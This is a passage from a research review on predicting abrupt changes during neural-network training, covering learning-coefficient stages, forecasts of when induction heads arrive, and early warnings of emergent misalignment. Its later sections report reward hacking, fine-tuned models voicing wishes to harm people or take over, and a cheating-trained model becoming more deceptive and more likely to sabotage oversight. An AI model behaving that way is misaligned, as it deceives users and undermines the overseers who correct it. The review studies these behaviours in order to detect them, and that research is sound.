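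Size can also blur the stages. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) analysed very large linear networks with correspondingly many patterns to learn. At first the networks' internal directions turn towards those in the data while the loss stays at its starting value. The networks then learn the patterns from the strongest down, but there are so many that the separate drops in loss merge into one continuous decline. This supports the idea that preparation comes before visible progress, but it also means that the theory doesn't always predict a jump. Michaud and colleagues could similarly build a smooth loss curve out of many small jumps.

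It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), no one has yet shown that saddle-to-saddle learning continues throughout the training of deeper networks. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the theory as most applicable to simple settings and early training, because noise and the combined effect of very many weights make it harder to apply to larger networks. Barez and colleagues also think the link is not fully established in realistic transformers.

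### Complexity against accuracy

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded, starts from the fact that many settings of the weights can make a network compute the same thing. Some solutions leave a lot of room for the weights to vary, while others work only if nearly every weight is exactly right. The local learning coefficient measures this. Take a solution and consider all nearby settings whose loss is higher by less than ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to

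ε^c

and c is the coefficient. For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its loss exceeds the minimum by a² + b². The settings within ε form a disc with an area of πε, so c is 1. If the excess is just a², then b can take any value, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, and c is ½. If it is a⁴, the ground is flatter still and c is ¼. A larger coefficient means a more complex solution, in the sense that it takes more information to specify. Each time we halve the permitted excess loss, we need c more bits to pin down the weights.

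The theory describes Bayesian learning, in which a learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and revises these probabilities with each example. Watanabe's formula for the free energy says which group of settings will be most probable. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

F = nL + c log n

where n is the number of examples, L is the loss per example and log is the natural logarithm. The lower the free energy of a solution, the more probable it is. With few examples, a simple solution can win despite its higher loss. But the first term grows faster than the second, so eventually accuracy matters more.

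Suppose one solution is simple, and a second has a loss that is lower by 0.01 but a coefficient that is higher by 5. The accurate solution wins once 0.01n is larger than 5 log n:

| Examples | Advantage of accuracy (0.01n) | Cost of complexity (5 log n) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 23,000 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 4,000 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 4 to 1 for the simple solution |
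| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | even |
| 4,500 | 45.0 | 42.1 | 19 to 1 for the accurate solution |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | 1,700 to 1 for the accurate solution |

The switch is abrupt although neither solution has changed. Varma and colleagues' account of grokking involves a similar trade-off, but there solutions are penalized for the size of their weights.

The two theories lead to different predictions. In saddle-to-saddle learning, the timing of a jump depends on the starting weights and the strength of the patterns, and the network becomes more complex with each jump. In singular learning theory, the timing depends on the amount of data, and the coefficient should change at a transition whatever the design of the network. The coefficient can also decrease, because a simpler solution with the same loss has a lower free energy.

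### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such changes during ordinary training. Nobody can calculate the coefficient of a transformer exactly, so they estimated it by varying the weights at random around their current values, with a preference for low loss, and measuring how much the loss rose on average. They did this for many checkpoints of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights and no MLPs. Wherever the estimate levelled off, they marked the end of a stage. Only then did they look for what had changed in the model:

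| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It began to use the order of tokens and learned common short phrases |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads developed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to benefit from earlier text |
| After 17,000 | They found no significant change |

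During the second stage, the heads that later formed the induction circuit had already begun writing to and reading from the same part of the residual stream. Neither the model's outputs nor its attention patterns showed this yet. This is a possible precursor, but the researchers knew which heads to examine because they had already seen the finished circuit.

They repeated the experiment with a transformer of about 50,000 weights that had to infer a numerical rule from examples in its input. It learned to do this between training steps 1,000 and 40,000. After that, the estimated coefficient fell markedly and many weights in the model's final layers went to zero. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large numbers, which would not have been visible in its average score alone.

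The coefficient also fell in the language model during the third stage. Saddle-to-saddle learning in linear networks doesn't predict a fall. Singular learning theory allows one, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full explanation is still missing.

A single coefficient for a whole model can't show where in the model a change is happening. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates a separate coefficient for each attention head in the same kind of language model, by varying only that head's weights. The heads started out alike and then diverged. A standard algorithm grouped them by how their coefficients changed during training, and the groups matched the types the researchers had identified from what the heads do. In the second layer, heads with low coefficients tended to follow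 simple rules, such as matching brackets, while those with high coefficients had memorised many phrases.

Wang and colleagues also measured the loss on different kinds of text. The model's two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. They predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. As expected, many of the predictions that worsened most when they ablated it involved punctuation and special characters.

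### Developmental interpretability

These experiments belong to a research programme called developmental interpretability. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues named it in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023) after developmental biology, which explains an animal by how it grows from an embryo. They propose to understand a network one transition at a time. *Developmental Interpretability*, a short description of the programme, gives its aim as "detecting, locating, interpreting, and preventing the sudden onset of (dangerous) capabilities".

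The founders begin their case for safety by arguing that "checking inputs and outputs in evaluations is generally not sufficient" to be sure that a system does what we think it does. If the people who test or decode a network knew when its structure changes, and in which weights, they would know "when and where to look". Ideally, developers could then stop training or prevent a dangerous ability or misaligned values from forming. Kendiukhov makes a similar point by comparing the study of a finished model to an autopsy.

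Some hopes for singular learning theory go much further than the results. In the 2024 AXRP podcast interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland said he hopes the theory will someday help detect whether a model is planning a treacherous turn, meaning that it behaves well only until it is powerful enough not to have to. In his 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, he compared AI to early steam engines, which people built before they had the science to prevent disasters.

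The founders also listed ways the programme could fail. Few important structures might form in sudden transitions, or transitions might be so frequent that they don't help researchers identify which structures are important. A transition might involve most of the network, so finding it would save no work. Researchers might also understand many transitions separately but be unable to combine them into an account of the whole model.

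### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that nobody trains neural networks by Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner considers all solutions at once and can shift its belief from one to another however far apart they are. Gradient descent, the usual training method, has to move between solutions step by step. The formula also uses the number of examples, not training steps, so it can't predict the step at which a model will change.

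Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but conjecture in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* that most sudden changes during training are transitions in the theory's sense, because the same landscape shapes both kinds of learning. They cite some support from a 2023 study of small autoencoders (networks that compress their input and reconstruct it), in which both kinds of learning switched abruptly between solutions and the estimated coefficient also changed suddenly. This is too little evidence to rely on for large models. But the coefficient could be a useful measurement even if the theory doesn't explain why gradient descent switches abruptly between solutions.

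The measurement takes extra computation at each checkpoint, and the amount multiplies when researchers want an estimate for every head and several kinds of text. The method also assumes that the weights have reached a minimum of the loss, which they usually haven't in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that their values are accurate, although they have reason to trust their ranking of the heads. More common measures may not be good substitutes. In the model that inferred numerical rules, Hoogland and colleagues found that statistics based on the curvature of the loss did not show the clear stage boundaries that the coefficient did.

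Important changes may also be too small to detect, or too numerous to investigate. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to appear as separate stages in a whole model's coefficient, but a dangerous ability might depend on a much smaller one. Measuring each head separately helps if the change is concentrated in a few heads.

A new ability may not be located in a particular set of weights. Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained small transformers on three kinds of modular arithmetic at once and examined how training had changed their weights. Simplifying the change in each weight matrix separately often destroyed most of the networks' accuracy. But Xu could restore 93 to 99% of it by keeping five directions of change, each running through all the matrices together. The networks had learned something simple that was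 spread across the matrices. The three abilities were still separable, since removing ten directions linked to addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and barely affected the other two tasks. Researchers trying to find the source of a new ability might therefore do better to look for such directions than for specific weights.

Hoogland and colleagues already knew from earlier research that a two-layer model would form induction heads, and they matched the stages to events after the fact. With enough measurements to choose from, a researcher can find a change that coincides with almost any stage. However, the team found similar stages in runs with other seeds, and they reported the last stage as unexplained.

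Wang and colleagues used the coefficients to find things they didn't already know, including an induction head that specialised in code and a circuit in which heads in both layers seem to cooperate to predict longer phrases. They found the circuit after noticing that some first-layer heads held less and less information about simple phrases from the third stage on, and other techniques supported the finding. This shows that researchers can use the coefficient to find unknown structure, at least in a tiny model whose training has finished. Hoogland and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether changes in the coefficient play any part in causing new abilities.

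## From explaining a jump to forecasting one

Barez and colleagues find that nearly all demonstrations in the field so far look back at jumps that had already happened. They advise against relying on an early-warning signal until it has predicted a jump in advance.

A warning signal looks better in hindsight than it is, because the researcher already knows what to measure and usually studies only runs in which the jump occurred. Ecologists face the same problem when they look for signs that an ecosystem is about to change abruptly. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, warns that researchers who choose records because they end in an abrupt change may mistake a chance fluctuation for a warning. It recommends also monitoring systems that never undergo one. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes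 of systems that always show the standard warning signs even though no abrupt change is coming.

Suppose an ability appears at step 6,500 of a training run. Finding its circuit in the finished model explains the jump. A monitor that goes off at step 6,450, when the score is already climbing, detects it. Forecasting the jump would mean predicting at step 5,500 that the ability will appear between steps 6,350 and 6,650.

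Forecasts also differ in what they predict. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) used oscillations early in training to predict whether a network would grok, but not when. A forecaster may need to predict both, because Baherwani and colleagues found that the random seed can affect whether an ability appears as well as when. It is hardest to predict which ability will appear when nobody has chosen one to watch for.

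### How to score a forecast

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) argues that earlier research offered warning signs but never scored them as forecasts, and it sets out rules for doing so.

The forecaster first has to define the event by a fixed level of performance. Howe twice used half of each run's own maximum instead, and both times unusual values late in training spoiled the definition. The forecaster may then raise one alarm per run, and the lead time is

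lead time = step at which the ability arrives − step of the alarm

An alarm that went off at step 1 of every run would never miss an ability and would give the longest possible notice, but it would be useless because it would also go off when no ability was coming. So the forecaster also needs runs in which the ability never appears. The false-alarm rate is the share of these runs in which the alarm goes off. Howe obtained such runs by making the ability impossible to learn, for instance by removing the training examples that reward it.

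The forecast should be an interval rather than a single step, and it should contain the true step as often as the forecaster says it will. Howe calculated this interval with split-conformal calibration. The forecaster makes predictions for some finished runs and records how far off each one was. The interval for a new run is the prediction plus or minus a margin large enough to cover nearly all of those errors. With 15 finished runs and a target of 90%, the standard method sets the margin to the largest error. The 90% rate holds only if the new run comes from the same setup as the finished ones.

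Finally, the forecaster has to write down every threshold and formula before the test runs exist, and then score them once.

These rules can change how a result looks. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor with a false-alarm rate of only 2% but a median lead of zero steps.

 The monitor therefore detected changes as they happened and did not forecast them.

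### Thirty networks that differ only in their seed

Howe applied the rules to induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying. Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language in which each token influences the next and stretches of text recur at varying distances. Thirty had two layers and differed only in their random seed. The other 15 could not develop induction, because ten were trained on text without repetition and five had only one layer.

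Induction counted as having arrived once copying gave a network an advantage of at least 2, in the units of the loss, at two tests in a row. The alarm depended on the previous-token head, which an induction head needs in order to work. It went off when a head in the first layer gave at least 10% of its attention to the previous token. Howe compared this alarm with two others:

| Signal | Rank correlation with the arrival of induction | Median lead |
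|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Early, slight improvement in copying | −0.03 | not useful for timing |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean the alarms came in the same order as the arrivals. The loss does as well as the previous-token head on this measure because it drops when induction is already arriving. Howe picked the loss threshold with hindsight to make the loss rule perform as well as possible, but in at least one run its alarm still came 25 steps too late. The original plan was to compare the rules by correlation alone, which Howe now calls a mistake.

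Howe used 15 of the networks to calibrate a rule predicting that induction will come 975 steps after the alarm, give or take 150. The prediction was right for all of the other 15. The alarm never went off in the networks that could not learn induction.

The achievement is smaller than the correlation suggests. All thirty networks acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Someone who knew this range could have predicted step 6,525 for every network, without looking inside any of them, and been off by at most 875 steps. Observing the previous-token head cuts that error to about 150 steps, but earlier runs of the same setup would already have given a rough date.

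New setups are a harder test. Howe froze and published the rule before training more networks. The first blind test used wider networks and training text with less repetition, and the interval was right for 10 out of 10 networks. The second used a new language of the same type, and the interval was right for 9 out of 10. Each test also included three networks that could not learn induction, and none of them set off the alarm.

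### A language built to fool the rule

The networks trained without repetition never developed a previous-token head, which surprised Howe. In that language the current token is enough to predict the next one, so looking further back brings no benefit unless the text repeats. The absence of false alarms might therefore have been specific to that language.

To test the rule, Howe designed a language in which the next token depends on the previous token as well as the current one, so a previous-token head is useful even if nothing repeats. Howe predicted in writing that the rule would fail, and it did. The alarm went off in all ten networks that could not learn induction, between steps 650 and 4,400.

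The repaired rule, which Howe had also written down beforehand, requires both the previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying to appear at the same test. Copying alone had set off some early alarms too, in two of ten runs. Requiring both signs gave no false alarms in either type of language. In the ten networks that learned induction in the new language, the alarms came in the same order as the networks learned it, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

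Across all the experiments, Howe counts no false alarms in 33 networks that could not learn induction, provided the rule suits the language. With only 33 cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. The failure of the simpler rule is probably the more important result for large models, where a part such as a previous-token head may serve many circuits and form for reasons unrelated to the ability someone is trying to forecast.

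### From a fixed offset to a proportion

The fixed offset of 975 steps held under two changes of setup, but Howe suspected it would not hold under every change. Halving the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, made the gap between alarm and arrival 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long.

The proportion was steadier. In 80 runs across all the setups, the alarm typically came 84.3% of the way to the arrival of induction. Dividing 1 by 0.843 gives the new rule: multiply the step of the alarm by 1.19. For the interval, Howe used factors of 1.11 and 1.36. The two rules compare as follows:

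| Alarm | Fixed offset | Factor of 1.19 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5,000 | 5,975 (5,825 to 6,125) | 5,950 (5,550 to 6,800) |
| Step 10,000 | 10,975 (10,825 to 11,125) | 11,900 (11,100 to 13,600) |

They nearly agree for an alarm at step 5,000, so the fixed offset did well at first. They diverge when slower training delays everything.

Howe had found the proportion by looking back at finished runs, so it needed its own blind test. In that test, the interval was right for all 5 networks, which were trained with a learning rate that no earlier run had used. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a rule that is right only 70% of the time would pass such a test about one time in six. The interval is also wide. For an alarm at step 5,000 it spans 1,250 steps, while all thirty original networks acquired induction within a span of 1,750 steps. The proportion is therefore most useful for a setup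 that nobody has run before.

Howe lists further limitations. The experiments cover one ability, using two-layer networks and artificial languages. Each blind test changed only one or two things. Nobody knows why the alarm comes at 84% of the way, or whether the figure would differ for other abilities or designs. Howe registered the predictions in a public code repository, not with an outside party.

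Forecasts of grokking, for which Howe had 466 runs, did much worse under the same scoring rules. In networks that classify images, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, but the lead disappeared when an intervention changed how the weights grew. In networks doing arithmetic, no rule kept false alarms to 5%, because runs that would never succeed showed stronger signs of progress than successful runs did before their jump. One measure that could be computed without the right answers had appeared to give a lead of 34,200 steps, but it failed on new runs. Howe concluded that it had mostly been detecting the experimenter's interventions. A general measure that works well in hindsight may therefore fail as a forecast.

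### A theory of the waiting time

Howe's rule gives no reason why the previous-token head should keep time. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, proposes one, based on the physics of how crystals form. If a circuit is useless until it is complete, training can't improve the last parts one by one. They have to come together by chance, and the ability appears when they do. Dong writes the rate at which this happens as

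J = N × ν × σ(c) × e^(−βK) − D

where

- N is the number of places where the circuit could form, such as attention heads without a fixed role;
- ν is how often training makes a chance attempt;
- σ(c) is the drive, which depends on the share c of the training data that rewards the circuit;
- K is the number of parts that must come together, and β is the cost of each;
- D is the rate at which training breaks up incomplete or finished circuits.

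Each additional part multiplies the wait by e^β. If β is 0.23, the value Dong estimates for real language models, the factor is 1.26. In an artificial task where an incomplete circuit gives no benefit, one more part multiplied the wait by more than 11.

The theory implies that the wait depends on how many parts are missing, not on the size of the whole circuit. Dong tested this on the odd-or-even problem, using networks that had already learned some of the relevant positions. With three positions still to learn, the median wait was 4,550 steps for a circuit of three parts, 6,225 for four and 5,412 for five. The lack of a steady increase is consistent with the theory, but the estimates are imprecise. Each 95% interval includes the whole range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps.

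In an earlier version of the experiment, networks added up several tokens. When the task was meant to require three or more parts, the networks found an algebraic shortcut that needed only two. Dong had therefore been timing the wrong circuit and withdrew those measurements.

The equation also predicts whether an ability will appear. If too little of the data rewards a circuit, the circuit breaks up faster than it forms, however long training lasts. Dong trained Pythia models with 70 million weights on ordinary text mixed with repeated passages. Induction did not appear in any of the 12 runs where repeated passages made up 26% or less of the mixture, but it appeared in 4 of 5 runs at 28%.

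To forecast when induction would arrive, Dong compared its training step with that of the previous-token head in five Pythia models and got a ratio of 1.241. If the previous-token head passes its threshold at step 600, the forecast for induction is step 745. Dong kept the ratio fixed and applied it to six other Pythia models, where the median error was 5%. OLMo-1B, a model from a different developer with different training data, had a ratio of 1.244.

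Pythia's public checkpoints skip from step 512 to step 1,000, and induction arrives in between, so Dong had to estimate the times by interpolation. The median error was between 4% and 13%, depending on the method. Howe found a previous-token score of 0.37 at step 512 in Pythia models, below the 0.5 that Dong's rule requires. If Dong's scores were similar, the score reached 0.5 and induction arrived between the same two checkpoints, so nobody could have dated the first event until the second had happened. A simpler version of the rule avoids this problem by using only the score at step 512. Its median error of 12.8% is the fairer measure of what Dong could have forecast.

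The Pythia models are also easy to forecast. Howe found that five of them acquired induction at the same point in training, as far as the checkpoints show, so predicting the same step for every Pythia model might do nearly as well as a forecast based on the previous-token head.

To derive the ratio, Dong assumes that before the circuit forms, training explores the available weight settings so thoroughly that the chance of success at the next step is the same however long the wait has lasted. Dong acknowledges that this is unproved. Waits in the harder artificial tasks did look like this, but that doesn't prove the assumption for real transformers. The assumption also makes it harder to explain why the errors on individual models are small. Radioactive atoms have the same property, which is why nobody can predict when a particular atom will decay, and the theory gives only a ratio between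 average waits. Dong's partial answer is that the stages of a run tend to be fast or slow together, so much of the variation cancels out in the ratio.

Dong's forecasts are compatible with the finding of Baherwani and colleagues that abilities arrive at random times, although Dong presents them as a counterexample. Even if the arrival time depends on the seed and nobody knows it before training, it can become predictable once the precursor has formed. Howe's thirty networks are the better evidence for this, because they differ only in their seeds.

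### Forecasts that need no circuit

Looking inside a network is only worth the trouble if simpler methods can't give the same warning. For induction, a developer can get a good estimate before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training steps before induction heads form is roughly

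U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of texts in each batch and C is the length of each text in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps. Doubling the number of texts reduces this to about 2,200, and doubling their length instead reduces it to about 1,800. The formula fitted models with between 50 million and 7 billion weights, with a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and actual numbers of training tokens. The size of the model made no significant difference. When they repeated six of the setups with two more seeds each, the times changed little.

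They also examined what determines whether induction heads form. None formed with texts of 16 tokens or fewer. In further experiments, they controlled how often a token recurred within a text and how reliably the same token followed it when it recurred. When a tenth of the tokens were recurrences, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 20% of the time or less.

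This forecast gives earlier warning than any alarm during training and requires no measurement inside the new model. It can't distinguish between runs with the same settings, which Howe's rule can do. It also depends on circuit research, since nobody would have looked for such a formula without knowing about induction heads.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, can do without circuits altogether. They wanted to predict when larger models would begin to succeed at a task on which all the available models were still guessing. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task. A model that fails with a few examples in its prompt may succeed after fine-tuning on thousands, and a slightly better model needs fewer. They measured how the loss at which success begins, E, changes with the number of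 fine-tuning examples, D, and fitted

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should succeed without fine-tuning.

They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the better checkpoints to see how far ahead they could predict. For MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, they could predict success in models trained with about four times as much computation, but for everyday knowledge and judging whether sentences are grammatical, they could do so only for models trained with about twice as much.

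An error of 0.1 in the predicted loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to solve a set of difficult programming problems at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest one, which has 70 billion weights. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model with about 325 billion weights. No such model existed, so they couldn't check the prediction. They also don't know why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change inside the model or bring out an ability that is already there, and research on circuits could help determine which.

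Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address a different kind of surprise, in which a finished model behaves well in a few thousand tests and then does something harmful when millions of people use it. Their solution resembles the reply to all-or-nothing scoring in that they measure the probability of the harmful output for each test prompt, even if the model never produces it. They then look at how the highest probability found, p, grows with the number of prompts. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor.

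Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has 1%. Then −log p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. Reducing it by a third twice more gives 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 13% for the worst of 100,000. (These figures are invented.)

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous substances and on choices such as whether to seek power. For the dangerous substances, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and theirs were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The method assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, which may not hold when people adapt their requests to get round a model's defences. It also doesn't estimate how uncertain its forecasts are.

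Other forecasts concern what happens during post-training. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Abahana and colleagues predicted reward hacking from signs such as how far a model had drifted from its starting point. Their predictions scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### What separates these forecasts from frontier models

Howe and Dong show that a jump can be forecast from inside a network, so the problem Barez and colleagues describe does not make forecasting impossible in principle. But both forecast induction, which is unusually convenient because it has a precise definition, a simple test and a precursor that researchers had known about for years. According to Howe, most of the abilities that worry people have no known precursor. Finding one requires the kind of research that produced the account of induction heads.

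A developer also rarely has anything to calibrate a forecast against. Howe could train dozens of networks on a single consumer graphics card, but a company training a frontier model has one run, and no matching run in which the ability is impossible. Howe suggests building such comparison runs by removing the data an ability needs, and thinks this could work at any scale. It would be expensive, and for a broad ability like planning it is unclear which data to remove. Smaller models could stand in for full-sized ones, but then the forecast depends on the two being similar enough. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by van der Wal and colleagues that compared training runs with different random seeds. Most runs acquired abilities at similar stages, but some differed substantially. A developer with a single run can't tell in advance whether that run will be one of the exceptions.

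The models in these studies are smaller than the largest commercial ones. Howe's networks have two layers, and Dong's largest model has 1.4 billion weights. Aoyama and colleagues trained models of up to 350 million weights and analysed existing ones of up to 7 billion. Companies also change their data and training methods from one model to the next, and Howe's fixed offset failed after a change that altered the pace of training.

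If the proportional rule held for other abilities, which nobody has tested, abilities that appear later in training would come with more warning. One that appears on the fiftieth day would come with about eight days' warning, and one that appears at the end of the first day with less than four hours. Induction is one of the early abilities, since large models acquire it within the first 1 or 2% of training.

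All of these methods start with someone choosing what to predict. Snell and colleagues need examples of the task, Jones and colleagues need to specify the harmful output, and Howe needs a circuit. The local learning coefficient and POLCA can find changes that nobody specified beforehand, but so far researchers have had to work out afterwards what changed.

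## Predicting changes of character during fine-tuning

Researchers have seen abrupt changes in how models behave as well as in what they can do. A model that suddenly learns to repeat a string is harmless, but one that starts deceiving its users just as suddenly might be dangerous.

Nanda and colleagues cited sudden reward hacking as one such change. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained networks of different sizes on four simulated tasks, such as directing traffic and setting rules during an epidemic. They rewarded the networks on nine flawed measures of success and also recorded how well each network served the real goal. On five of the nine measures, larger networks served the real goal worse, and on four of those five the drop was sudden. In one task, the networks controlled cars joining a motorway. The goal was short journeys, but the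 networks were rewarded for average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Networks above a certain size kept the cars stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because most vehicles were already on the motorway, but it also raised the average journey time.

These jumps are between separately trained networks, though, not within one. Reward hacking doesn't always get worse with ability. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests of the same program. The gap was smaller for more capable models, but even the strongest had one.

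### Emergent misalignment

More recent research is about changes within one model during fine-tuning. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. Models trained on secure code did not do this. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

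How often it happens depends heavily on the questions. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the original rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and got more misalignment than from insecure code. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so losing that training can't fully explain the misalignment.

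Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models they trained on insecure code, only two, with 235 and 671 billion weights, became misaligned with both random seeds. Smaller models can also become misaligned. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues produced models with only 14 billion weights that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

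The rates are rough. Another model usually judges the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the result depends on the judge, the cutoff and the questions. A single rate can also fail to distinguish a loss of ability from a change of character, and two models with the same rate can misbehave in quite different ways.

### Does the behaviour change when the weights turn?

Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a model that would still produce the effect. They left the original weights alone and trained an adapter, a small addition to one of the model's weight matrices. With the smallest possible adapter, the output of that matrix becomes

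output = Wx + s(a·x)b

where x is the input, W is the frozen matrix and s is a fixed scale. Training adjusts only a and b, two lists of numbers. The product a·x measures how well the input matches a, and the adapter then pushes the output along b by that amount. Everything the model has learned from the bad advice is therefore in one pair of directions, which researchers can follow from step to step.

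According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Turner and colleagues found that the direction for misalignment forms within a narrow window of training steps. The change appears in the adapter's weights and in how misaligned the model becomes when researchers scale the adapter's effect, which is a weaker result than a jump in the model's ordinary answers at the same step. The same paper reports that Arnold and Lörch found the behaviour changing substantially later than the peak in the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly training is pushing on the weights. If this holds up, the peak is an early warning of the change, but detecting it requires no interpretability, since any developer can plot the gradient norm.

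It may not hold up. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the small-adapter experiment with risky financial advice and then alternated between bad and good advice. To detect turns, they took the adapter's position five steps earlier and five steps later, and compared the directions of the two as seen from its present position. The comparison gives −1 if the adapter is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has doubled back. They saw a spike at about step 200 in the first phase, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misalignment, and it didn't return in the later phases. (The behaviour they compare it with seems to come from a run with larger adapters, so this isn't a clean test.)

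They also nearly reported a false result about recovery. Training on forty examples of good advice seemed to fix the model permanently, since it stayed well behaved even when they resumed training on bad advice. Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. So far, the turn in the adapter is an interesting observation about some runs, and I would not base a warning system on it.

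### A feature that rises before the tests fail

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied the model's activity instead of its weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a collection of 2.1 million. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then tested them by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activity while it runs.

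The researchers named the most effective feature the toxic persona. In ordinary text, it activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. An increase in this feature also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

To test whether the feature could be used to detect misalignment early, the researchers mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. In the health models, misalignment appeared in the tests once 25% of the advice was bad, and in the code models once 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5%, where the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

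This is some of the best evidence that an internal measurement can reveal a problem before behavioural tests do. But each mixture produced a separate model. The feature rose at a lower share of bad data than malicious behaviour did, but nobody saw it rise in a model that turned malicious later in training. It is also debatable whether an alarm at 5% bad data would be a warning or a false alarm, because that model may have been harmless.

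Another of their results makes the alarm look more justified. A model they had trained to cheat on programming problems also scored 0% on the main test, although its toxic persona feature had become more active. Other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, had questions that brought it out, and were comparing models before and after a short fine-tuning. They also tried ranking the features using only the training data, without the misalignment questions. The top 100 included the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features, but someone would still have to work out which of the hundred were dangerous.

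### Persona vectors

A researcher who already has a trait in mind can skip the search. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, as directions that correspond to traits such as malice, sycophancy (flattering the user) or a tendency to hallucinate (make things up). The method needs only a description of the trait. The model answers the same questions under two sets of instructions, one telling it to show the trait and one telling it to avoid it. The persona vector is the difference between the averages:

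v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it)

Suppose the activity consists of two numbers. When the model shows the trait, its activity is (4, 1) on one question and (6, 3) on another, which averages to (5, 2). When it doesn't, its activity is (1, −1) and (3, −3), which averages to (2, −2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0.8).

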